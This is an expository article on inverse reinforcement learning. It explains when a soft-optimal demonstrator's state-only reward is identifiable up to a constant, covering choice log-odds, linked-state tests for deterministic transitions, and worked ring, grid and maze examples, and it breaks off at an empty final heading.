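# When a single environment determines a state-only reward: transition conditions for soft-optimal demonstrators

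## Soft-optimal demonstrators, state-only rewards and what "up to a constant" means

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number for each situation the agent can get into, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward, but there are plenty of examples of people doing the task well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. A team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

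Different rewards can produce identical behavior, and no amount of observation can then tell them apart. This ambiguity shrinks considerably if the agent picks its actions by a softmax rule (probabilities that rise smoothly with an action's value) and its reward depends only on its current state. Under these two assumptions, an observer in some environments can recover the reward except for a constant added to every state's reward, while in other environments much more of the reward remains undetermined.

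### The environment and the agent

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), the chance that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. For a warehouse robot, the states might be squares of floor and the actions four directions, and T would account for the chance that a wheel slips. At each step the agent collects a reward r(s,a). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

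An agent that maximizes only discounted reward can choose one best action in each state and never randomize. An observer then learns only that this action was at least as good as the others, not by how much. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give the degenerate case of a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and therefore fits any behavior.

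Random choices carry more information, and the usual way to model them is to reward the agent for randomness. The entropy of a choice, H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it takes all actions equally often. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximizes the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH, where the temperature λ > 0 is the weight on entropy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the term for the optimal policy under this kind of objective over a fixed number of steps, and shows that any positive weight on entropy makes that policy unique.

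Two functions describe how such an agent evaluates its situation. The soft value function V(s) is the best discounted total of reward and entropy bonus obtainable from state s, and Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent's next action is a, leaving out the entropy bonus for that first choice. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

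The first equation splits the worth of an action into what it pays now and what it leads to. The second comes from a small optimization inside each state. The agent chooses probabilities m(a) to maximize Σ_a m(a)Q(s,a) + λH(m). At the optimum Q(s,a) − λ log m(a) has the same value for every action, which makes m(a) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). That is the softmax rule, and putting it back into the objective gives the formula for V. The denominator of the softmax is exp(V(s)/λ), so taking logarithms leaves

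λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

An observer can learn about the reward only through this identity. If λ = 1 and the agent takes one action e ≈ 2.7 times as often as another in the same state, their Q-values differ by 1. As λ falls towards zero, the agent approaches a standard reward maximizer, and as λ grows, its choices approach uniform. The observer has to know λ in advance, because multiplying λ and every reward by the same factor leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

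The softmax rule gives every action positive probability, so if every state is reachable from every other, a long enough record contains every state-action pair repeatedly. Estimates from simple counts then converge to the true π and T, as Cao and colleagues point out. We can therefore set estimation error aside and ask which rewards are possible when π, T, γ and λ are known exactly.

### The same model in economics

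Economists call this model dynamic discrete choice and attribute the randomness to private shocks rather than an entropy bonus. Before each decision, the agent sees a new shock for every action, adds it to Q(s,a), and picks the action with the largest sum. The observer does not see the shocks, so the choices look random. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale λ, the result is the same soft Bellman equations, with choice frequencies that follow the softmax rule and an expected largest sum of λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

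Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent for λ = 1, meaning that the same reward and discount give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over recorded trajectories. Shocks with a nonzero mean only shift all the values by a constant. Recorded states and actions therefore cannot show which model is correct, and the two camps disagree about which is more natural. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy, and they interpret the entropy term as the average contribution of the shocks that the observer missed. This dispute does not need to be resolved to recover a reward, because a result about what behavior determines in one model also holds in the other. According to Kang, the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar had the basic negative result in 2002, well before the machine-learning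 version.

### One policy, as many free numbers as states

To see that negative result, substitute the formula for Q into the identity and solve for the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The observer knows every quantity on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any function v on the states can replace V, and that the formula then gives the only reward for which v is the soft value function and π is the optimal policy. With this reward, the right side of the second Bellman equation becomes λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equations, and they have no other solution because γ is below 1.

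Suppose an agent with λ = 1 takes the left road with probability 0.8 and the right road with probability 0.2. Setting v to zero everywhere gives rewards of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61, which describe a short-sighted agent that gets more reward from the left road itself. A different v describes a far-sighted agent that gets the same reward from either road but prefers where the left one leads. Both agents take the left road with probability 0.8. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods, a popular group of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted.

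Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to one, so it supplies n(k − 1) in all. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, one for each state, and these are the values v(s). With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 30 independent numbers, but the reward has 40 unknowns. More data from the same environment does not help, since the count already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

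Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy in the same environment therefore differ by w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s'), where w is the difference between their value functions.

Reinforcement learning researchers already knew this expression as potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, wanted to speed up learning by adding hints to the reward without changing the best behavior. They added γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s', where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. The γΦ(s') added when the agent arrives at s' cancels the −Φ(s') added when it leaves, because the second term comes one step later and is discounted by γ. Over an endless path only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions cannot change it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting,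 the hints must add up to zero around any loop, or the agent will go round in circles to collect them. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behavior without further assumptions about the environment. The freedom in Theorem 1 is the same transformation with Φ = −w, averaged over the next state.

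### Why a reward that fits is not enough

Any of these rewards is enough to imitate the agent in its current environment, but not necessarily to predict what it will do after a change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when policy does, so a model fitted to old behavior fails when the government needs it to predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that the historical record contains almost no evidence on what a lower tax would do. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated their choices under other taxes. The simulations favored a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline. Such simulations depend on correct preferences, and a substitute that merely fits the old choices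 could favor the wrong policy.

A shaped reward contains the average of w over next states, computed with the old transitions T. In a new environment with transitions T', the shaping would be harmless only if it used the average under T'. The discounted averages differ by γ Σ_s' [T'(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)] w(s'), which generally varies from action to action. An agent trained on the shaped reward in the new environment therefore has preferences among actions that the demonstrator did not have. Shaping as Ng and colleagues defined it avoids this problem because the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it stays harmless under any transitions. This no longer holds once an observer averages the term into a reward for states and actions. Researchers call a learned reward without this problem disentangled.

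### Restricting the reward to states

One way to remove the freedom is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, r(s) instead of r(s,a). This rules out preferences about the action itself, such as a driver's dislike of the effort of turning. The assumption reduces the number of unknowns from nk to n, while the policy still provides n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which is n or more when there are at least two actions. An observed policy can also show that the assumption is false, because some policies are not soft-optimal for any state-only reward.

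Counting does not settle the matter, though, because some of the facts may be redundant. If r(s) explains the policy, so does r(s) + w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s'). This new reward is state-only exactly when, in every state, the average of w over next states is the same for every action. A constant w always meets this condition, and if no other w does, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant. Whether another w does depends entirely on T. If all actions have the same effect, the agent acts uniformly at random whatever its reward, so every state-only reward fits. At the other extreme, if the agent can move with certainty from each state to any state, w must be constant. Most environments of interest lie between these extremes.

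### The constant that remains

Even in the best case, the reward is determined only up to a constant. Adding c to V in every state adds c − γc = (1 − γ)c to the reward in every state and doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. Equivalently, raising every reward by b raises every value by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, two value functions that differ by 100 everywhere correspond to rewards that differ by only 1. Rawat and Rust note that when the discount is close to 1, a large error in the level of V causes only a small error in the Bellman equation, so numerical methods often get the shape of V right and its level wrong.

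In an endless task the constant is harmless, since every policy collects the same extra b/(1 − γ). It is equally harmless when each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. It stops being harmless when the agent can end the episode early, because the extra reward then accrues only for as long as the agent stays. Take λ = 1, γ = 0.9, and one state in which the agent either stays or leaves for good, with nothing to gain or lose afterwards:

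- With a reward of −1 per step, V ≈ −0.51 and the agent stays with probability 0.39.
- With a reward of +1 per step, V ≈ 10.0 and the agent stays with probability 0.9999.

The two rewards differ by a constant, 2, so an observer who had recovered the reward up to a constant in some endless task would have no reason to prefer either. This is consistent with the theory, which treats the end of the episode as one more state. If that state also gave a reward of 2 per step forever, the shift would add as much to the value of leaving as to the value of staying, and the agent would again stay with probability 0.39. The agent's behaviour changes because the reward is shifted everywhere except at the exit, which is what happens when software fixes the value of a finished episode at zero.

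An exit can also help the observer. If the observer knows that leaving is worth zero, the identity gives λ log(π(stay)/π(leave)) = γV(s). The observer can then use the 39 percent in the example to compute V ≈ −0.51 and, from that, the reward of −1, including the constant.

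## Turning choice probabilities into equations for the value function

If the reward depends only on the state, the identity linking choices to values becomes

λ log π(a|s) = r(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

Each action in each state gives one such equation, and r(s) and V(s) are the same in all the equations for a given state. Subtracting one of these equations from another therefore removes both terms.

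### Subtracting a reference action

Pick any action as the reference and call it a0. Subtracting its equation from the equation for action a in the same state leaves

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s)] = γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a0)] V(s').

The bracket on the left is the log-odds of a over a0, the logarithm of how many times more often the agent picks a than a0. The observer can compute it from the recorded choices, so V is the only unknown in the equation. Because the reward depends only on the state, the agent prefers one action to another only when it leads to better states, and the log-odds measure how much better. The observer can solve for V first and then work out the reward.

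Economists call half of this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper. For λ = 1, Kang states it as log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a0). It holds for any reward, because a softmax policy depends on the Q-values in a state only through their differences. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the whole ambiguity of the reward to this fact, since raising every Q-value in a state by the same amount leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the reward depends only on the state, a and a0 have the same immediate reward, so their Q-values differ only in future value.

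With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) of these equations for the n values V(s). Cao and colleagues write them with one matrix per action, ΔT(a) = T(a) − T(a0), which has a row for each current state and a column for each next state:

λ Δlog π(a) = γ ΔT(a) v, for every action a.

Each row of ΔT(a) is one probability distribution minus another, so its entries sum to zero, and multiplying the matrix by a constant vector gives zero. The equations therefore determine V at most up to an additive constant. The choice of a0 does not affect the solutions, because subtracting the equations for any two other actions gives the equation that compares those actions directly.

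### When a state-only reward exists, and when it is the only one

Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues says that some state-only reward explains the policy if and only if this system has a solution v. One direction is the subtraction above: if a state-only reward explains the policy, its soft value function solves the system. For the other direction, take a solution v and define

r(s) = λ log π(a0|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a0) v(s').

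This is the reward formula from their Theorem 1, evaluated at a0. Because v solves the system, the formula gives the same number for every action, so the reward depends only on the state. By Theorem 1, v is then the soft value function for this reward, and the observed policy is optimal for it.

Suppose a solution exists. Any two solutions differ by a function w that every difference matrix sends to zero. This is the earlier condition of equal averages, written in matrix form. According to Corollary 3, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the only such w are constant functions. The "if" direction holds because a constant w only shifts the reward by a constant.

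Conversely, adding a non-constant w to V changes the reward by different amounts in different states, so the new reward is not a shifted copy of the old one. The change in state s is w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a0) w(s'). Where w is largest, the average of w over next states is at most max w, so the change is at least (1 − γ) max w. Where w is smallest, the change is at most (1 − γ) min w by the same argument. These two changes differ by at least (1 − γ)(max w − min w), which is positive because w is not constant.

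The policy affects whether a state-only reward exists but not whether it is unique, so an observer who knows how an environment works can check uniqueness before collecting any demonstrations. If transitions are deterministic, the observer only needs to check whether all states are linked.

### A ring of three states

Three states A, B and C form a ring. The action "right" moves the agent from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and "left" moves it the other way. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the true values are V = (0, 1, 3).

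| State | Right leads to | Left leads to | V | Log-odds of right over left | π(right) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 0 | −1.8 | 0.14 | −2.85 |
| B | C | A | 1 | 2.7 | 0.94 | −1.77 |
| C | A | B | 3 | −0.9 | 0.29 | 1.76 |

In state A, for example, the log-odds of moving to B rather than C are 0.9 × (V(B) − V(C)) = 0.9 × (1 − 3) = −1.8. The second Bellman equation then gives the reward r(A) = 0 − log(e^0.9 + e^2.7) ≈ −2.85. State C has the highest reward, and the agent tends to move there from both of its neighbors.

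Now suppose that the observer sees only the choices. Dividing the three log-odds by 0.9 gives

- V(B) − V(C) = −2
- V(C) − V(A) = 3
- V(A) − V(B) = −1

If V(A) = 0, the second equation gives V(C) = 3 and the third gives V(B) = 1. The probability of going right in A is 0.142, so the observer calculates the reward there as log 0.142 + V(A) − 0.9 × V(B) ≈ −1.95 + 0 − 0.9 = −2.85. The left action gives the same reward, −0.15 + 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.85. The same calculation in B and C gives the other two rewards in the table.

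Setting V(A) = 0 was arbitrary. With V(A) = 10, the same equations give V = (10, 11, 13) and rewards of −1.85, −0.77 and 2.76, each higher by (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, and the choice probabilities do not change. Adding a function w to V preserves the choice probabilities only if the expected value of w at the next state is the same under both actions in every state. This requires w(B) = w(C), w(C) = w(A) and w(A) = w(B), so w must be constant.

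### What the discount does

The method requires a positive discount. If γ = 0, the right side of every equation is zero and the agent chooses uniformly at random, whatever the state-only reward. Cao and colleagues state Corollary 3 for any γ from 0 up to 1, but its conclusion fails at γ = 0. The ring still passes the test on its difference matrices there, even though the agent's choices don't depend on r. A small positive γ is enough in principle, but it magnifies errors, because the observer divides the log-odds by γ to get differences in V. With γ = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds becomes an error of 2 in the value difference.

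The data also don't determine the discount. V enters the system only through the product γV, so if v solves it with discount γ, then (γ/γ')v solves it with any other positive discount γ'. By Theorem 5, each of these solutions has a corresponding state-only reward. An observer of the ring who wrongly assumed γ' = 0.5 would find V = (0, 1.8, 5.4) and rewards of −2.85, −0.97 and 4.16. An agent with this discount and these rewards would make exactly the same choices as the demonstrator, although it cares less about the future and gets a much larger payoff in C.

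Economists ran into this problem in their own version of the model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit Charles Manski with observing that, without restrictions on the reward, a model with a discount of zero can reproduce any choices. The state-only assumption rules out zero unless the agent chooses uniformly, but it allows every positive discount. Abbring (2020) similarly concludes that an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some variable has no effect on the immediate payoff, does not in general narrow the discount down to one value, contrary to a common intuition.

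A wrong λ does less damage, because it only rescales the reward, while a wrong γ distorts its shape.

### Testing the state-only assumption

Only two of the ring's three equations are independent, because the differences V(B) − V(C), V(C) − V(A) and V(A) − V(B) add up to zero for any V. The three log-odds must therefore also add up to zero, as they do here (−1.8 + 2.7 − 0.9 = 0). If they don't, no state-only reward explains the choices for any positive γ and λ.

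This gives the observer a test. Suppose the agent gets a bonus b whenever it goes right, perhaps because turning left is awkward. The bonus adds b to the log-odds in each state. It also changes V, but the value differences still cancel around the ring, so the three log-odds sum to 3b. For example, a bonus of 0.5 gives a sum of 1.5.

Other preferences pass the test. Suppose the agent gets an extra 0.9 for going right in A, loses 0.9 for going right in C, and has remaining rewards that make V equal (0, 1, 3) again. Its log-odds are then −0.9, 2.7 and −1.8, which sum to zero. An observer who assumes a state-only reward can fit these perfectly with V = (0, 2, 3). The table compares the reward this observer infers with the agent's actual reward.

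| State | True reward, going left | True reward, going right | State-only reward the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.04 | −2.14 | −3.04 |
| B | −1.77 | −1.77 | −0.77 |
| C | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The observer infers that C has an advantage of 1.81 over B and sees no sign of error, but the agent earns 3.71 more for going left in C than in B.

Even a short-sighted agent can pass this test. If its reward for each action is log π(a|s), it makes the same choices as the original ring agent, but only because it likes going right in B and dislikes it in A and C. Its log-odds still sum to zero, so the observer recovers −2.85, −1.77 and 1.76 and concludes that the agent is trying to reach C.

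### Why two actions give little power

How much the test can catch depends on the number of surplus equations. Cao and colleagues remark that their system has nk equations for n unknowns, so having a solution is a real restriction on the policy. Their count includes the n equations that compare a0 with itself, which read 0 = 0, so the useful number is n(k − 1). If the environment determines the reward up to a constant, n − 1 of these equations are independent, and the number of surplus equations is

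n(k − 1) − (n − 1) = n(k − 2) + 1.

Each surplus equation is a combination in which V cancels, as in the sum around the ring, so the log-odds must satisfy it whatever the reward.

With two actions, the formula gives one condition for any number of states. If there are 100 states, the observer has 100 log-odds and only one condition to check. The other 99 independent patterns of action preference produce a perfect fit and a wrong reward. With four actions and 100 states, there are 300 log-odds and 201 conditions.

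Adding a third action to the ring shows the difference. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is and has no special preference for staying. As before, V = (0, 1, 3), and the agent gets a bonus of 0.9 for going right in A and a penalty of 0.9 for going right in C. The log-odds of staying over going left in B are 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) = 0.9, which implies that B is worth 1 more than A. But the observer had concluded from the log-odds of right over left that B is worth 2 more. These values contradict each other, so the state-only assumption fails. With the third action, there are four surplus equations instead of one.

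Environments that determine less of the reward have more surplus equations, because fewer of their equations are independent. If all actions have the same effect, every equation is surplus, and the test is whether the agent chooses them with equal probability.

Economists have long tested models this way. Abbring shows that exclusion restrictions have empirical content because they rule out some choices that the unrestricted model allows. Magnac and Thesmar treat the Bellman equations as conditions that averages in the data should satisfy. They estimate the unknowns from as many conditions as they need and note that researchers can test the rest.

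### Testing with a finite record

With real data the estimated log-odds almost never sum to exactly zero, so the observer needs to know how far from zero the sum could be by chance. If an agent visits a state N times and takes one of two actions with probability p, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about 1/(N p(1 − p)). With 1,000 visits to each state of the ring, the variances are about 0.008 in A, 0.017 in B and 0.005 in C. The standard error of the sum is the square root of their total, about 0.17.

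A uniform bonus of 0.2 for going right would move the sum to 0.6, more than three standard errors from zero, and the observer would very probably notice it. A bonus of 0.05 would move the sum by less than one standard error, and the observer would usually miss it. More than half of the variance comes from B, where the agent goes left only 6 percent of the time, so extra visits to B would reduce the variance most.

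The calculation is simple because each state of the ring contributes one independent estimate. With three or more actions, the estimate of log π(a0|s) appears in every equation for state s, so an error in it affects them all. Magnac and Thesmar warn of the same problem in their two-step procedure, where the choice frequencies estimated in the first step enter all the equations of the second. They recommend the standard corrections for two-step estimates. If transitions are random, errors in the estimated T add to the uncertainty.

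### Other reasons for a failed test

A sum far from zero shows that something in the model is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Magnac and Thesmar list the assumptions their equations need, and two of them apply here.

One assumption is that the agent's beliefs about the transitions are correct. If an agent overestimates the chance of slipping when it goes right, it uses the wrong average of V to value that action. Its log-odds may then violate the condition even though its reward depends only on the state.

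The other is that the random shocks behind the choices are independent from one period to the next, given the state and the action. This rules out lasting unobserved differences between agents. Suppose the record mixes the original ring agent with a second one that is indifferent between all states and so goes right half the time, with each agent contributing half the visits to every state. The pooled frequencies of going right are 0.32, 0.72 and 0.39, and the log-odds are −0.75, 0.94 and −0.43, which sum to −0.24. Each agent passes the test by itself, but the mixture fails because log-odds are not a linear function of probabilities. The failure would be hard to distinguish from noise with 1,000 visits to each state but clear with 10,000. Where possible, an observer should therefore test each demonstrator separately before concluding that the reward depends on actions.

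### When no exact solution exists

Sampling error alone will usually leave the system without an exact solution. If the environment passes the test of Corollary 3, Cao and colleagues suggest in their Remark 7 using the least-squares solution for v, which is then unique up to a constant. The error in each equation is exactly r(s,a) − r(s,a0), so putting this v into the formula of Theorem 1 gives a reward that still varies with the action, but as little as possible in the least-squares sense.

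In the ring, least squares amounts to subtracting the mean of the three log-odds from each of them. Take an agent with V = (0, 1, 3) and a uniform bonus of 0.5 for going right. Its log-odds are −1.3, 3.2 and −0.4, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 gives −1.8, 2.7 and −0.9, the log-odds without the bonus, so the observer recovers the correct V. The leftover 0.5 in each state is the bonus.

This works only because the bonus is the same everywhere. If V is still (0, 1, 3) but the agent gets a bonus of 1.5 for going right in A and none elsewhere, the log-odds are −0.3, 2.7 and −0.9. Their mean is again 0.5, and least squares assigns an error of 0.5 to every state, as it did for the uniform bonus. It therefore returns the wrong V, (0, 1.56, 2.44). The size of the errors measures how badly the assumption fails, but we can't tell from their pattern where the agent has a preference.

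With three or more actions, the choice of reference action also affects the result, because the sum of squared errors counts only differences from a0. An observer can avoid this by minimizing the variation of r(s,a) across all the actions in each state. The weights on the equations matter too. If the misfit is sampling noise, the noisiest log-odds should receive most of the correction. With the variances above, B would receive 56 percent, A 27 percent and C 16 percent, instead of a third each. If the misfit comes from a real preference among actions, these weights have no justification. More data distinguishes the two cases, because only the noise shrinks as the record grows.

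## Testing an environment with deterministic transitions

Whether a state-only reward is unique up to a constant depends only on the transitions. When the transitions are deterministic, the observer can check this by sorting the states into groups, without matrix algebra. The reward is unique up to a constant if all the states end up in one group. Each additional group leaves one more number in the reward that no amount of data from this environment can determine.

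### Linked states

The condition comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call two states one-step linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step. If X is linked with Y and Y with Z, then X is also linked with Z. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked with every other. In the three-state ring, an agent in A can move to B or C, so B and C are linked. An agent in B can move to C or A, so C and A are linked too, and the ring is decomposable.

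Whether two states are linked depends on which states the agent can enter them from. For example, two rooms off the same corridor are linked even if their doors lock behind the agent and it can never get from one room to the other.

The name refers to a step in Fu and colleagues' proofs. If we know the sum f(s) + g(s') for every possible move from s to s', and all states are linked, we can decompose this sum into f and g, each up to a constant. Cao and colleagues think the name is unfortunate and use "reward-decomposable" instead. They also point out that the original definition doesn't say precisely what role the agent's actions play. This matters only when transitions are random, because with deterministic transitions two different next states always require two different actions. With random transitions, linking is also no longer enough, as the next section shows.

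### Why linking settles the question

When transitions are deterministic, action a leads from state s to a single state, next(s,a), so the average of w over next states is w(next(s,a)). A function w therefore leaves the agent's choices unchanged and keeps the reward state-only exactly when, in each state s, w(next(s,a)) is the same for every action a.

Cao and colleagues prove in Corollary 4 that, with deterministic transitions, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. As before, γ must be positive. Suppose first that all states are linked. Two one-step linked states are both successors of a common state, so w has the same value at both. Chains of such links connect all states, so w has the same value everywhere, and by Corollary 3 the reward is unique up to a constant.

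Now suppose that some states are not linked. Take one group of linked states and set w = c in the group and w = 0 outside it. The successors of a state are all linked with each other, so they are either all inside the group or all outside it, and w has the same value after every action from that state. Since w isn't constant, Corollary 3 implies that the observer can't identify the reward.

The second half of the proof also shows why the agent's choices can't reveal how much it values being in the group. From some states, every action leads into the group, and from the rest, none does, so the agent never chooses between entering the group and staying out.

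The formula w(s) − γw(next(s,a)) gives the change to the reward:

- States in the group gain c.
- States that lead into the group lose γc.
- States that do both gain (1 − γ)c.

The agent loses γc in reward one step before it enters the group and gains c when it arrives. After discounting, these cancel whichever action the agent takes.

### Counting the groups

The proof gives an algorithm for testing an environment:

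1. Put each state in a group of its own.
2. For each state, list the states that its actions lead to and merge their groups.
3. Count the remaining groups.

The test takes one pass through the states, in any order. The observer only needs to know which states can follow which. A grid with a million squares and four moves requires at most three million merges, which a computer can do quickly.

If G groups remain, w can take a different value in each, so it has G free values. One combination of these is the constant that always remains, so the other G − 1 are additional ambiguity. Each additional group also gives the observer one more test of the state-only assumption. With n states and k actions, the number of independent equations falls from n − 1 to n − G, so the number of surplus equations rises to n(k − 2) + G.

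With two actions, each state can merge at most one pair of groups, and it takes n − 1 merges to get from n groups to one. The environment therefore fails if, in two or more states, both actions lead to the same next state. For example, a maze with long corridors in which the agent can only walk forward fails.

An observer may have only a record of moves rather than a full map. Every link in the record is real, but some may be missing because the agent never made those moves. Running the algorithm on the record therefore gives an upper limit on the number of groups among the recorded states. If it finds several, the observer needs either more data or an argument that the groups can never merge. For such an argument, the observer can look for a property of the next state that the current action can't affect. Any such property can serve as w if it varies between states.

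### A reward that cancels itself

The smallest interesting environment that fails the test has three states. From S the agent goes to A or B, and from either of them it returns to S. A and B are linked because both are successors of S. S is the only successor of A and of B, so it is linked with neither, and the states form two groups, {A, B} and {S}. Adding c to r(S) and subtracting γc from both r(A) and r(B) does not change the agent's choices.

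Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and suppose the true rewards are 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B. The log-odds of A over B are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent goes to A with probability 0.86. From this probability, the observer can calculate that the reward in A is 2 higher than in B, but not how the reward in S compares with either.

With c = 5, the alternative rewards are 5 in S, −3.5 in A and −5.5 in B. The reward in A is still 2 higher than in B, and the agent still goes to A with probability 0.86. Now suppose the environment changes so that the agent can also stay in S. The table compares the discounted totals of two plans that start in S, ignoring the entropy bonus.

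| Reward | S | A | B | Alternate between S and A | Stay in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Alternative | 5 | −3.5 | −5.5 | 9.74 | 50 |

Under the true reward, the agent should keep visiting A, whereas under the alternative it should stay in S forever. In the old environment, the agent had to take the penalty in A or B before it could get the reward of 5 in S again. The new action lets it get the 5 repeatedly without the penalty. This also happens with less extreme alternatives. Staying has value 10c and alternating has value 4.74 + c, so staying is better under the alternative for any c above about 0.53.

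Fu and colleagues use this environment in a different proof, with the same rewards and no discounting. They move the rewards of A and B onto the actions in S, so that the agent receives 1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads to B. When they swap the destinations of the two actions, an agent trained on the moved reward still chooses the first action, which now leads to B. So a reward that depends on actions can fail when the transitions change. As the table shows, restricting the reward to states doesn't prevent this failure in an environment that isn't decomposable.

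### Rings and grids

In a ring where the agent can move left or right, each state links its two neighbors, so links connect states two places apart. In a ring of five states, numbered 1 to 5, these links form the chain 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which includes every state. In a ring of four states, A, B, C and D, the links connect only A with C and B with D. The observer can compare A's reward with C's and B's with D's, but cannot compare rewards across the two pairs. Adding c to the rewards of A and C and subtracting γc from those of B and D changes nothing the observer can see.

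The four-state ring has two surplus equations, one more than the three-state ring. The log-odds of right over left in A depend on V(B) − V(D), and those in C depend on V(D) − V(B), so the two log-odds must add up to zero. The log-odds in B and D must also add up to zero.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this failure in a grid where the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. If we color the squares like a chessboard, every move changes the color of the agent's square. All squares of the same color are linked with each other, but no white square is linked with a black one. A 10 × 10 grid therefore has two groups of 50 squares, and the observer can add c to the reward of every white square and subtract γc from the reward of every black one.

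The error shows up once the agent can stand still. With γ = 0.9, staying on a white square forever then appears to be worth 19c more than staying on a black one, on top of any real difference. An agent trained on this reward would consider a square's color when choosing where to stop, even though color did not affect the demonstrator's reward.

In rings and grids, the agent can reverse every move. If it can walk from s to t to u, it can also walk from t to s, so s and u are both successors of t and are linked. So any two states joined by a walk with an even number of steps are linked. When every move is reversible, all states are linked exactly when the agent can get from any state to any other and some round trip has an odd number of steps. Going once around the five-state ring is such a trip. In the four-state ring and on the chessboard, every round trip has an even number of steps.

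In many grid environments, an agent that walks into a wall stays on its square, which is a round trip of one step. From a white square next to a wall, the agent can then move to a black neighbor or stay where it is, so the two colors merge. One such square is enough to merge the colors across the whole grid. Two grids with the same map can therefore give different results if one lets the agent bump into walls and the other removes those moves. Diagonal moves also merge the colors, since a diagonal move followed by two straight ones can bring the agent back in three steps.

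### Start states and end states

Suppose each episode begins in a start state that the agent leaves immediately and can never re-enter. No state leads to it, so it is linked with no other state and forms its own group. The observer can add any number to its reward without changing any other state's reward or any choice. Cao and colleagues explain that this reward can't influence a decision because the agent leaves at once and never returns. If the rest of the environment is linked, the observer still learns every other reward up to a shared constant. The start state's unknown reward matters only if a new environment lets the agent return there, for instance if a delivery robot that used to leave its depot once a day can now go back to recharge.

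Even a return to the start doesn't always determine the missing reward. If the last state of each episode leads only to the start, the start state has a predecessor but is still not linked with any other state. The agent needs at least one state where it can choose between the start and another state.

An end state can cause a more serious problem. Suppose reaching a goal finishes the task, and we model the end as a state called "done" that the agent never leaves. Only the goal and "done" lead to "done", and neither has any other successor, so "done" is a separate group even if all the other states are linked.

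In a maze with γ = 0.99 and zero reward in "done", one possible reward is −1 in every ordinary square and 0 at the goal. Another is 0 in every ordinary square and 100 at the goal. Setting w = 0 in "done" and w = 100 everywhere else turns the first reward into the second, because it adds 100 − 99 = 1 in each ordinary square and 100 at the goal. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent is penalized for time spent in the maze or rewarded for reaching the goal.

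These explanations predict different behavior if the maze gets emergency exits that also lead to "done". If we ignore the entropy bonus, an agent 20 steps from the goal expects a total of about −18 from walking there under the first reward, so it prefers to leave. Under the second, it expects about 82 and continues to the goal. In the earlier example, where the agent could stay or leave, knowing that leaving was worth zero let the observer determine the constant. That knowledge doesn't help here because the demonstrator never chose between "done" and anything else.

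### Clocks and speeds

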